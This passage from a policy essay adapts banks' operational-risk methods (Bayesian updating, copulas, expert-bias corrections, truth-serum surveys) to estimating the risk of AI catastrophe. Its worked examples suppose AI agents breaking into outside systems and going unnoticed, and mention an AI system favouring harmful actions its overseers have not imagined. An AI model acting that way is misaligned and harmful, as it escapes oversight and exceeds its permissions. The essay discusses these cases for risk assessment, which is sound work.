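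The result is a weighted average of the recorded rate and the panel's rate, in which the panel's rate gets the same weight as b years of records.

The analyst finds a and b by asking an expert for a best estimate and a range. In Shevchenko and Wüthrich's example, the expert expects 0.5 losses a year and gives a two-thirds chance that the true rate is between 0.25 and 0.75. The matching prior has a shape of 3.4 and a rate of 6.8 years. One year without a loss lowers the estimate to 0.436, and a second lowers it to 0.385. If the bank introduces a new control, the expert can revise the distribution before the next year's data come in. A developer's panel could do the same when a much more capable model comes into use.

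This works well for events that happen fairly often. Suppose one panel expects two break-ins by AI agents a year, another expects 20, and each estimate gets the same weight as half a year of records. If 18 break-ins occur over the next three years, the estimates become 5.4 and 8.0 a year, which reduces the disagreement from a factor of 10 to about 1.5.

### When nothing has happened

Suppose two panels estimate the annual rate of a catastrophe that has never occurred. Both use a shape parameter of 0.5, which expresses great uncertainty. The first panel uses a rate parameter of 25 years, which gives a mean of 2% a year, and the second uses 250 years, which gives a mean of 0.2%.

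| Record | First panel's mean | Second panel's mean |
|---|---|---|
| No data yet | 2% | 0.2% |
| Five years, no catastrophe | 1.67% | 0.196% |
| Fifty years, no catastrophe | 0.67% | 0.17% |
| Five years, one catastrophe | 5% | 0.59% |

After five years without a catastrophe, the panels' estimates still differ by a factor of 8.5. They would come within a factor of two only after 200 such years. Even a catastrophe would leave them 8.5 times apart, although in practice both panels would probably discard their priors and start again.

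The record also barely helps an outsider choose between the panels. Five years without a catastrophe had a 91% chance under the first panel's prior and a 99% chance under the second's, so someone who trusted both equally at first should move only from 50:50 to 52:48 in favour of the second. If the early years involved weaker systems and should count for only half as much, the first panel's estimate falls to 1.82% instead of 1.67%. For catastrophes, the estimate therefore comes almost entirely from the panel, and the formula mainly shows how little the data have added.

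The means also don't show how unsure each panel is. The first panel's prior puts 90% of its probability between about 0.008% and 7.7% a year, and the upper figure is nearly a thousand times the lower. Much of the second panel's range, from 0.0008% to 0.77%, lies inside the first panel's.

Updating the panel's estimates is more useful for the early steps of a scenario because they leave records, such as how often agents break into outside systems and how long they go unnoticed.

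The size of losses raises the opposite problem, because the data can count for too much. For a simple power-law tail above a threshold L, Shevchenko and Wüthrich put a gamma prior on 1/ξ, the inverse of the tail index. After n losses x₁ to xₙ, its posterior mean is

(a + n)/(b + ln(x₁/L) + … + ln(xₙ/L)).

Suppose the panel believes that ξ is about 1 and its opinion counts as much as ten losses, so a and b are both 10. A hundred recorded incidents that by themselves give ξ = 0.8 would move the combined estimate to about 0.82. The panel's view then has little effect on the result, which is reasonable only if catastrophes arise in the same way as the hundred small incidents. An analyst who doubts that should keep the panel's estimate for catastrophes separate.

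Limits on a prior can also determine the answer in advance, because no amount of data can move a Bayesian estimate to a value the prior excludes. Shevchenko and Wüthrich suggest ruling out values of ξ that make the mean loss infinite, and one of their numerical examples allows nothing above 0.5. Moscadelli's estimates of ξ for actual bank losses, from about 0.6 to 1.5, all exceed that limit.

### Three sources at once

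Banks had a third source, the losses of other banks. Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, make the industry's losses the prior and treat both the bank's own losses and its experts' opinions as evidence:

posterior(λ) ∝ prior from industry data × P(own losses | λ) × P(expert opinions | λ).

For AI, the prior would come from incidents at all developers, and the evidence would come from one developer's incidents and from a panel that has studied that developer's systems.

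The weights are easiest to see for the typical size of a loss, measured by its logarithm. Each source gets a weight proportional to its precision, which is the number of observations divided by their variance. Suppose the industry average has a variance of 1, the developer has five losses with a variance of 4 each, and three experts give opinions with a variance of 1 each. The precisions are 1, 1.25 and 3, so the weights are 19% for the industry average, 24% for the developer's five losses and 57% for the three expert opinions.

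That result depends on the experts making independent errors. Lambrigger and colleagues concede that real experts' opinions tend to be correlated, so adding experts can't remove the uncertainty. If the correlation between any two experts is 0.5, three provide only as much information as 1.5 independent experts, and ten provide as much as 1.8. AI researchers who read the same papers and use the same tests could easily be that correlated.

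The formula also requires the experts to form their opinions without seeing the losses that are entered into it separately. This conflicts with the advice to give a panel a briefing pack full of incidents. If the panel has already raised its estimate because of a break-in, entering that break-in as data counts it twice. One remedy is to choose a cutoff date, show the panel everything from before it, and update the estimate only with later events.

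Lambrigger and colleagues also assume that the experts are right on average, and add that only the regulator could recognise a bias, because no one else sees the whole market. In their simulated example, the true rate is 0.6 losses a year and the industry average is 0.5. With few years of data, the combined estimate beat the alternatives even when the expert's estimate was 0.4. But that estimate was only a third too low, a small error compared with the tenfold gap between the two panels above.

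*A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) gives experts a smaller role. They state only how risks compare, for example that one cell's tail is heavier than another's, and the overall level comes from the data. Each cell's estimate also draws on the bank's other cells, and the bank's estimate draws on industry data, more heavily where losses are few. In the paper's ten-cell example, a cell's own losses get a weight of about 45%.

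Because only the ratios matter, the result doesn't change if an expert understates every risk by the same proportion. Lambrigger and colleagues object that the model can be too sensitive to these ratios. The model also needs losses somewhere in the pool, so it suits AI incidents that several developers have experienced, such as data leaks or service failures, but not catastrophes.

### How far does a scenario shift the curve?

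Dutta and Babbel begin with the curve fitted to recorded losses and ask how much a scenario would change it. They use simulation to give the scenario its proper frequency:

1. State the scenario as m losses between a and b in t years.
2. Draw t years of losses from the fitted model.
3. Count how many fall between a and b. If there are fewer than m, draw the missing ones from that part of the curve and add them.
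4. Refit the curve to the enlarged sample.
5. Repeat this at least 10,000 times and take the median result.

They then calculate the change of measure, a term from the pricing of financial options:

change of measure = probability of the loss range after refitting ÷ probability before.

A value near 1 means that the curve already allowed for the scenario. A very high value can mean that the curve is wrong, that the scenario is practically impossible or that the firm can't insure itself against the risk. A regulator can't tell from the value which explanation is correct, but can use it to decide where to ask questions.

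Dutta and Babbel tried the method on one institution's losses, using 16 scenarios and five types of curve that had all passed the usual tests of fit. With all 16 scenarios included, the change of measure for the most severe one was 2.7 with a log-logistic curve and 34 with a lognormal curve. How surprising the scenarios were therefore depended heavily on the choice of curve, even among curves that fitted past losses about equally well. Dutta and Babbel prefer the log-logistic curve because it agrees better with the scenarios, which is a good reason only if the scenarios themselves are sound.

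The method gives the panel little influence over the result. In the earlier worked example, 20 incidents a year exceeded $1 million, and a tail index of 0.8 gave a 1.1% annual chance of a loss above $1 billion. Suppose the panel expects such a loss once in 25 years, or 4% a year. Twenty-five simulated years contain about 500 losses. If none is above $1 billion, the analyst adds one, say of $2 billion, and refits the curve. By a rough calculation, the tail index rises to about 0.85 and the annual chance to 1.5%. The change of measure is less than 1.4, whereas matching the panel's figure would take 3.6. One added loss has little effect on a fit to about 500 others, and a reader who saw only the refitted curve wouldn't know how far the panel disagreed with it.

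Scenarios can raise the probability that the records imply, but never lower it. This protects the estimate against managers who understate a danger, but it also prevents the method from correcting records that exaggerate one. Dutta and Babbel warn that the method can't work from scenarios alone, and that it may become unstable when the number of scenarios exceeds 5–10% of the losses recorded in a year. With 20 losses a year, this allows one or two scenarios. The method therefore suits only grid cells with many incidents, such as service failures or ordinary cybercrime.

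### Adding imagined events to the record

*Dark Speculation* deals with the cells where history is empty. Its model, which like the banks' models adds up a random number of losses of random size, gives each category k of catastrophe a rate λₖ and an average loss mₖ. It sets aside smaller, steadier losses and has to leave out the catastrophes that nobody has imagined. The expected annual loss from the rest is the "process-knowable risk estimate",

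sum of λₖmₖ over observed categories + sum of λₖmₖ over imagined categories.

For observed categories, λₖ is the number of events divided by the years of observation. For imagined categories, underwriters estimate both λₖ and mₖ from written scenarios.

This formula works badly for an analyst who relies on history alone. If a catastrophe has never happened, its estimated rate is zero, and so is the estimated variance of that rate, which is the rate divided by the number of years. The analyst would therefore give the catastrophe no chance of happening, with no uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* instead assumes that the analyst still has a probability π of noticing an imagined category. The expected shortfall for each category is then (1 − π)λₖmₖ. A category with a 1% annual rate (λₖ) and an average loss of $50 billion (mₖ) has an expected annual loss of $500 million. An analyst with a 20% chance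 of noticing it misses $400 million of that on average. The shortfall is largest in the early rounds of scenario writing, because other people gradually become aware of the same dangers.

One weakness of the comparison is that it measures the shortfall against the underwriters' estimates, not the true risk. If the underwriters overstate a rate tenfold, the formula treats the excess as the other analyst's error. The model allows for mistakes in the estimated losses but assumes that they average to zero. *Dark Speculation* also considers "hyperanxious" estimates, which could push the total over a limit that triggers a ban. It guards against them by separating scenario writers from underwriters, which helps only if the underwriters are sceptical.

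The method also assumes that one catastrophe doesn't make the next more likely. *Dark Speculation* concedes that real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new technique, and that damage can spread from power grids to transport and finance. An AI system might also favour harmful actions that its overseers have not imagined, in which case publishing the scenarios would have a drawback. Finally, the method requires every category to have a finite average loss, which rules out a tail index of 1 or more.

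The estimator averages over rounds of speculation, which is correct if the scenarios in a category are repeated estimates of one underlying rate. If they are separate ways for a disaster to happen, the category's rate is the sum of their rates. Ten scenarios with a 0.1% annual chance each give 0.1% in the first case and about 1% in the second.

An expected loss is also not the probability that a regulator wants. The same ingredients can supply that probability, however, if underwriters estimate for each category the chance that an event exceeds the harm threshold h. With independent categories, the annual probability of at least one such event is

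1 − exp(−sum of λₖ × P(loss in category k > h)).

Suppose three categories have annual rates of 1%, 0.5% and 0.2%, and the chances of exceeding h are 10%, 20% and 50%. Each contributes 0.1%, for a total of about 0.3% a year.

### Developers that fail together

Adding up risks in this way ignores anything that makes several developers fail at once, such as a shared training method, supplier or attacker. Dutta and Babbel could assume independence because they had seen very little sign of dependence in bank losses. Bank losses are a poor guide to the AI industry, where three companies supply the models behind most deployments.

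Statisticians often describe dependence with a copula. Rank each developer's possible years from best to worst on a scale from 0 to 1. A copula C is the joint distribution of those ranks. For two developers with losses X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ ≤ x₁ and X₂ ≤ x₂) = C(F₁(x₁), F₂(x₂)),

where F₁ and F₂ are the developers' separate loss distributions. Sklar's theorem guarantees that any joint distribution can take this form. The analyst can therefore estimate each developer's risk first and choose the link between them afterwards. Perrier proposes copulas for AI systems that work in sequence, and names four families to choose from: Gaussian, t, Clayton and Gumbel.

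The choice of family can matter as much as the strength of the link. In this table, a developer "fails" in a year that falls in the worst 1% or the worst 0.1% of its distribution. The Gaussian and Gumbel rows have the same overall rank correlation (a Kendall's tau of one third).

| Link between two developers | Both fail, if each has a 1% chance | Both fail, if each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
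| Independent | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Gaussian, correlation 0.5 | 0.13% | 0.005% |
| Gumbel | 0.42% | 0.04% |
| Always fail together | 1% | 0.1% |

If two developers each have a 1% chance of failure, a joint failure is 13 times as likely under the Gaussian copula as under independence, and 42 times as likely under the Gumbel copula. The Gaussian copula's dependence also weakens for rarer events. If one developer has a one-in-a-thousand failure, the other has one too in about 5% of cases under the Gaussian copula and 41% under the Gumbel. Data on ordinary incidents could hardly distinguish the two copulas.

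Assuming that developers fail independently can slightly overstate the chance that at least one fails and greatly understate the chance of a very large combined loss. The chance of at least one failure is 1.99% under independence and 1.58% with the Gumbel link, because some of the failures coincide. If each failure costs $60 billion, only a joint failure pushes the total above a $100 billion threshold, and the Gumbel link raises the probability of that from 0.01% to 0.42%.

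Bankers did not settle how to estimate such links. *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013), a review of ways to combine data sources, describes the Bayesian approach as convenient but lists dependence among the problems still under debate. *Dynamic operational risk* (Peters, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2009) presents a model in which the rates and sizes of different losses change over time and those changes are linked. An AI version of this model could let a jump in capability raise every developer's risk in the same year.

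No joint catastrophes are on record, though, so the choice of copula for AI is a matter of judgement, and few experts have intuitions about Kendall's tau. A panel could more easily estimate the probability of shared causes. If each of two developers has a 0.6% chance of failing through its own faults, and there is a 0.4% chance that a shared flaw or attack makes both fail, the joint probability is about 0.4%, close to the Gumbel figure. People can also debate a named cause, and a developer can reduce the risk from it, for example by using a second supplier.

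### Reporting the result

A single combined figure leaves out most of what a regulator needs. For the two panels above, the average after five years without a catastrophe is about 0.9% a year, which matches neither panel's view and comes almost entirely from the first panel's estimate. It would be better to publish the updated estimates of 1.67% and 0.196% side by side, with the original 2% and 0.2%, so that anyone can see how little the record changed them. If the rates stay constant, the two posteriors imply a 13% and a 1.9% chance of at least one catastrophe over the next ten years.

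Touzet and colleagues describe five levels of detail for risk estimates, from a worst case alone to a family of curves. Each curve shows the probability of exceeding each level of harm, and the spread between curves shows how uncertain the estimate is. For AI, each expert or group could have its own curve. Readers could then see whether the experts agree on the probability of a $1 billion accident but disagree on the probability of a million deaths.

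The last part tests how much each input changes the answer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* does this for its models of cyberattacks, reporting how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty in the total. The next table applies this test, with invented ranges, to the earlier path from a break-in to $1 billion of damage, which had a central estimate of 0.006 events a year. The third column shows the result of changing one input at a time. The last column assumes that errors in the inputs are independent and measures the spread on a logarithmic scale.

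| Input and main source | Range | Events a year | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins a year (records) | 4 to 9 | 0.004 to 0.009 | 3% |
| Nobody stops the agent within a day (records and panel) | 10% to 40% | 0.003 to 0.012 | 9% |
| It reaches a system on which many depend (panel) | 1% to 25% | 0.0012 to 0.03 | 50% |
| Damage exceeds $1 billion (panel) | 2.5% to 40% | 0.0015 to 0.024 | 37% |

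If the errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 0.0006 to 0.06 events a year. If the inputs are all at their lowest or all at their highest values, the range widens to between 0.0001 and 0.36. The second case is plausible when the same people supplied most of the inputs, since an expert who underestimates one step may underestimate them all.

In this example, nearly nine-tenths of the uncertainty comes from the two steps that depend on the panel, so better incident records would remove very little of it. A regulator should spend most of its effort on those two steps. It should also keep the experts' original estimates alongside any figures later corrected for the experts' stake in the result.

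## Correct for experts who have a stake in the answer

Many of the people who best understand the most capable AI systems work for the developers, so they stand to gain or lose, financially or otherwise, from the panel's estimate. Lambrigger and colleagues' formula for combining opinions assumes that experts are right on average. A shared stake violates that assumption, and a larger panel doesn't correct the bias. If every insider reports half the true probability, the average of five hundred insiders' estimates is also half the true probability.

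### Who pays if the estimate is too low

Banks had a reason to keep their estimates low, since a lower estimate meant they had to hold less capital. But if the estimate was wrong, the bank usually bore most of the loss itself. The bank in the first example bore €8 billion of a €10 billion loss.

An AI developer would bear only a small share of the damage from a catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion and the catastrophe does $5 trillion of damage. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so at least nine-tenths of the damage falls on others. Now suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year and halves the annual probability of the catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%. On average it saves society $5 billion a year, but it saves the shareholders only $0.5 billion. If the developer's staff put the original probability at 0.02%, the safeguard would appear to save society only $0.5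 billion a year, so it would look like a waste of money for society too.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that developers are to an extent "judgment-proof", meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might do, so the threat of lawsuits won't make them careful enough. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives competition for market share and founders' overconfidence as further reasons for too little care. Developers' employees often own company stock, and a delayed release can let a competitor get ahead. These employees would also be among the victims of a global catastrophe, which gives them a good reason to want the right answer, but everyone else shares that danger and only they gain from their stock.

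Honest insiders can also give estimates that are too low. Trout argues that the most successful developers are probably those that most underestimate the risks. This is a form of the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the bidder who most overvalues the prize tends to win it. Suppose the true probability of a catastrophe is 1%, and ten companies each make an estimate that is typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about 0.2%, and the three lowest will centre on about 0.3%. If those three companies build fastest because they see the least reason for caution, a panel that consults the leading developers will get sincere estimates of about 0.3%.

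Selection also affects individuals, and it can skew expert opinion in either direction. People who think the danger is great may refuse to work for a developer, but others join its safety team for that reason. Outside the companies, people who think the danger is negligible rarely make a career of studying it.

### What banks did with their own risk models

The best evidence that self-interest affects risk estimates comes from banks, whose estimates researchers could compare with later losses or with other banks' estimates. Three studies did this for trading and lending, where outcomes are known much sooner than in operational risk.

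*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013. Each bank reported a daily trading loss that it expected to exceed on only one day in a hundred. If that estimate is accurate, losses should exceed it an average of 0.63 times in a quarter of 63 trading days. The average over 497 bank-quarters was 0.54, close to the expected rate, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 1.52 in 2007–2009.

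The researchers then tested whether banks short of capital made larger errors. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the next quarter, an increase of more than twice the average number. The comparison allowed for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that hit all of them in the same quarter. A bank's model might still have deteriorated just when its capital fell, so Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of a regulatory threshold. Regulators put a bank with five or more exceedances in a year under closer scrutiny and could raise its capital requirement. A bank with four therefore had a strong reason to avoid a fifth, but less to lose from further exceedances once it had crossed the threshold. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceedances in the next quarter as banks just below it,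 and it is hard to see why the quality of their models would change so sharply at that point.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies the gradual introduction of Basel II in Germany. For a time, the same company could have one loan from a bank whose required capital depended on its estimate of default, and another from a bank whose required capital did not yet depend on its estimate. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but the estimates that affected required capital were 22% to 29% lower. Banks charged similar or higher interest on the loans with these lower estimates, which suggests that they knew the risk was no smaller. If regulators had used actual default rates, the required capital for loans under the new approach would have been €34.7 billion (76%) higher.

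The bias was greatest for loans that banks made after the reform. Estimates hardly changed when an old loan moved to the new approach, so the bias did not come from openly lowering the estimates for existing loans. Behn and colleagues think the most natural explanation is that banks used their discretion to reduce their capital requirements, but they allow for other explanations. An incentive can therefore distort a model without anyone deliberately entering a false number, and an auditor who looks for altered numbers may miss the distortion.

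*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares the default probabilities that fifteen banks in the United States estimated for large loans they shared. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. The gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty was as large as one percentage point, while the median estimate was 0.7%. The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it did not arise just because weak banks were less cautious by temperament. It was also concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less and banks have more room for judgement.

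Multiplying by 1.3 or 1.4 would remove the gap that Behn and colleagues found, which is small compared with the tenfold gap between the two panels in the earlier example. But the banks were estimating frequent events, and a supervisor could eventually check their estimates by counting the defaults. Behn and colleagues also found a larger bias under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more quantities themselves. An estimate of AI catastrophe consists almost entirely of judgement, so the bias could be much larger, though nobody has measured it.

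### Insiders and outsiders on the pace of AI research

A 2026 dispute over how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research shows how a developer's published estimate can differ from its private one. The speedup matters because faster progress leaves less time to find and fix dangers. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much. Progress meets the threshold if the company observes or expects that speed and can plausibly attribute it to AI.

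According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI of less than a factor of two. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the independent evaluator, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

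In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's published wording therefore understated the acceleration, or at least the company's doubts about it. This doesn't establish a motive, since an editor may have left out the doubts for brevity or confidentiality. A panel would have avoided much of the problem by asking the company for a range instead of a sentence.

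Outsiders had made a larger error in the same direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed safety researcher outside Anthropic, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. Some six weeks before METR published its findings, Anthropic had put the figure at 1.5 or more in the documentation of a new model. Most of METR's team then settled on about two, although they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had a stake in the answer, but its figure was closer to METR's than Greenblatt's was, because it could see its own unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the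 public can't fully check METR's estimate.

Insiders also volunteered bad news that autumn. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. In early November, the company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company's August report had already raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

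Some insiders have warned about AI despite the financial cost to themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. He put the chance that AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. His willingness to lose that much money suggests he was probably sincere, but he could still be wrong, and other people can benefit from high estimates. A developer's warnings can advertise the power of its products or support rules that burden smaller rivals, and a company that sells shares has a legal reason to disclose its risks. Outside researchers depend on grants to study the danger, and insurers profit from selling cover against it. A regulator therefore can't assume that insiders' estimates are always too low.

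### Why a fixed correction fails

A statistician could add the uncertain bias to the model. Suppose five insiders' estimates centre on 0.2% a year and five outsiders' estimates on 2%. Each expert's individual error is typically a factor of three. The insiders also share a bias, typically a factor of three in an unknown direction, and the outsiders share an error from missing information, typically a factor of four. As with correlated opinions, averaging reduces only the individual errors. On a logarithmic scale, the variance of each average is

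insiders: (ln 3)²/5 + (ln 3)² ≈ 1.45

outsiders: (ln 3)²/5 + (ln 4)² ≈ 2.16.

Weights in proportion to precision are then 60% for the insiders and 40% for the outsiders, and the combined estimate is 0.5% a year.

If the regulator instead decides that insiders understate the risk by a factor of three on average, it raises their 0.2% to 0.6%, and the combined estimate nearly doubles to about 1%. But the regulator has no record of catastrophes from which to estimate that factor. If it published the correction, insiders could also cancel it by dividing their figures by three beforehand. Trout proposes changing what experts gain from their answers, so that the regulator has less to correct.

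### Trout's indemnity scheme

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) argues that the threat of a lawsuit can't make developers careful about the worst disasters, because no company or insurer could pay for them. Trout proposes charging developers beforehand, through a government programme that would cover their liability for disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer that trains a model above a certain amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government couldn't compensate anybody for human extinction, so for that risk the fee would work purely as a tax.

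The fee would depend on how much harm each disaster would do and how likely it is. A government agency would estimate the harm, and public and private experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the probability in a regular survey, for example once a year. A developer that had skipped the last survey could not train a new frontier model until it took part in another. Part of the revenue would pay for safety research, with larger public top-ups for projects that several developers support. Under the standard matching formula, a project that received $1 million from each of five developers would end up with $25 million in total, while a project that received $5 million from a single developer would get no top-up.

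Trout prefers a survey to government inspection because it should cost less and draw on more private knowledge. Developers could also reveal what their secrets imply about the risk without revealing the secrets. He contrasts his fee with the one that American nuclear plants paid for their government indemnity. That fee was a multiple of the plant's maximum output, so it gave operators no reason to run the plant more safely. But his example of a survey question is about the likelihood of disaster for "an AI trained on compute x". If the fee were based on that question, a careful developer and a careless one would pay the same amount for the same computing power. To reward care, the survey would need questions about particular developers or particular safeguards.

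To get honest answers, Trout relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. It pays people for answers that nobody can check. Each expert chooses one answer from a list and predicts what share of the other experts will choose each answer. Experts then earn points for choosing an answer that proves more common than the group predicted, and for predicting well. An expert who chooses answer k scores

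ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α × sum over all answers j of x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of experts who chose answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of all the experts' predictions of that share, and yⱼ is this expert's own prediction. The positive number α sets how much the predictions count. The second term is at most zero, and equals zero when the expert predicts every share exactly.

The first term rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who thinks the danger is high predicts that more colleagues will agree than the rest of the panel predicts, and so expects "high" to be the surprisingly common answer.

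### When lying pays better

Suppose a panel of 100 experts has to say whether a training run's chance of causing a disaster is "high" or "low". They all know that the evidence is equally likely to be worrying or reassuring, and that half of them will privately conclude "high" if it is worrying and one in ten will if it is reassuring. An expert who concludes "high" therefore believes there is an 83% chance that the evidence is worrying. If everyone else is honest, the first term of that expert's score is as follows.

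| The expert answers | If the evidence is worrying | If it is reassuring | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "High" (honest) | +0.43 | −0.95 | +0.20 |
| "Low" (dishonest) | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.19 |

Honesty gains 0.39 points on average. At $100,000 a point, it is worth about $39,000.

Suppose the expert answers on behalf of a developer that has to pay the fee. The government estimates the disaster's damage at $100 billion and counts each "high" answer as a probability of 2% and each "low" as 0.2%. The fee for each training run is the average probability times the damage. Changing one answer in a hundred from "high" to "low" reduces the average by 0.018 percentage points and saves the developer $18 million per run, which is about 460 times what the honest answer is worth.

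Trout anticipates this conflict, and one of his remedies is to make the rewards much larger. In this example, honesty pays only if each point is worth more than about $46 million, or $460 million if the developer trains ten models under the same fee. An independent academic couldn't accept those stakes, because honestly answering "high" would cost them $43 million if the evidence turned out reassuring. The government could reserve those stakes for developers, who can afford to lose.

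It could also ask individual employees in confidence. Someone with $5 million of shares in a $500 billion company owns 0.001% of it, so they gain only $180 when the company saves $18 million. The original reward of $39,000 easily outweighs that, as long as the employer never learns who gave which answer.

Trout also proposes leaving a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. The developer then gains nothing directly by understating the risk, but its answer still affects its competitors' fees. Trout describes the result as a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the developers would pay less if they all understated the risk, but each does better individually by not understating it. In the example, though, a developer can exaggerate the risk instead, because a false "high" would add about $18 million to every competitor's fee and nothing to its own. A handful of companies that answer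 the same survey every year could also learn to understate the risk together without any agreement, because each would see its fee rise whenever the others stopped doing so. And all of them would still benefit from a low published estimate if it reassured investors or legislators.

The scoring rule also works only if experts expect most of the others to be honest, so Trout wants independent experts to form the vast majority. The average then gives little weight to what insiders know. If five insiders have good reason to put the probability at 10%, and 95 outsiders put it at 1%, the average is 1.45%. Insiders may even score worse for reporting what they know. Prelec's proof assumes that experts with the same opinion also make the same predictions about everyone else, but an insider who has seen a secret test result knows that most of the panel hasn't. Suppose this insider expects 8% of the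 panel to answer "high", but the panel has predicted 15%. An honest "high" scores ln(0.08/0.15) = −0.63, and a false "low" scores +0.08, so the insider does better by lying even without a fee.

Independent experts are also hard to find. Evaluators outside the companies often need a developer's permission to see its systems, and sometimes to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's (2026) *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although the company made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

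Trout proposes heavy fines for collusion and modest rewards for whistleblowers. Fines can deter secret agreements, but companies that share an incentive to understate the risk can all do so without an agreement. He would also bar participants from surveying other experts shortly before the official survey, because the scoring rule requires predictions based on private knowledge, not on a recent poll. But other people publish such polls anyway, including Saeri and colleagues in their Delphi study. Panels that share answers between rounds have the same problem, so a regulator could apply the scoring rule only to the private estimates from the first round. Trout concedes that the rule needs more testing, and the available experiments did not involve respondents with millions of dollars at stake.

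### Simpler remedies

A panel can reduce the effect of interests without an elaborate payment scheme, for example by treating a developer's staff as witnesses rather than voters. They present test results, explain incidents and answer questions, then leave before the others estimate. This removes their direct influence on the estimate but keeps much of what they know. The panel loses the judgement they can't put into words, such as an engineer's sense that a safeguard works only because nobody has seriously attacked it. Witnesses also choose what to bring up. A developer that expects bad results to count against it may run fewer tests, so the regulator would have to specify some of them itself.

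Publishing experts' interests would do less harm to the panel, though it might lose a few people who value their privacy. Each expert, including outsiders, would list shares, recent employers, grants, consulting work and any job offers from developers. But readers wouldn't know from the list how far to adjust an estimate, and they may adjust it in the wrong direction if they assume that every shareholder plays down the danger.

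Reporting insiders' and outsiders' estimates separately keeps nearly all the information. In the example with 0.2% and 2%, a reader would learn more from the two figures than from a combined 0.5%, especially if each group explained the gap. The insiders may have seen a safeguard work, or the outsiders may have thought of a route to disaster that the insiders missed. Separate reporting is harder with small groups, because if one of three insiders gave a high estimate, colleagues could easily guess who it was. The regulator may also need a single number. If it always uses the higher estimate, either group can raise the result alone, but neither can lower it alone.

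Forecasts about the near future can reveal a bias that an expert doesn't notice. Suppose a developer's staff give a 10% chance to each of twenty unrelated events in the coming year, such as a customer defeating a particular safeguard, and six of them happen. If 10% were right, six or more would happen only about 1% of the time, so the staff are probably too optimistic. Bank regulators used the same check when they counted exceedances. The check takes a year or more, and the developer can influence some of the outcomes, for example by delaying a release. Weighting people by their scores would also give little or no weight to experts who understand the systems well but are poor at expressing what they know as probabilities.

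The remaining remedy is to make it safer for insiders to disagree with their employer, so that the estimates draw on more of what they know. Staff could send estimates and reasons straight to the regulator, and the law could stop companies from taking back shares or enforcing agreements to stay silent when someone reports a danger. California's SB 53 already protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and a researcher on another team may see the warning sign first. If reports are confidential, the other experts can't question their anonymous colleague and may not be allowed to see the evidence. A company that fears disclosure may also share test results with fewer of its own staff, leaving fewer people who know enough to object.

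A practical procedure could combine most of these remedies. Everyone, including the developer's staff, would first give a private estimate and state their interests. The staff would then testify, and the outsiders would revise their estimates without the staff present. The regulator would publish the staff's original estimates next to the outsiders' revised ones, so it would not have to guess how much self-interest had shifted either set.

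## Have a regulator test the estimate and give it consequences

Bank supervisors could not check a bank's estimate of its 99.9th-percentile annual loss against outcomes, because a larger loss should occur only about once in a thousand years. They therefore examined how the bank had reached the estimate before they allowed it to determine the bank's capital requirement. A regulator who receives an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe needs to examine it in a similar way and decide what should depend on the result.

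### How supervisors examined a bank's model

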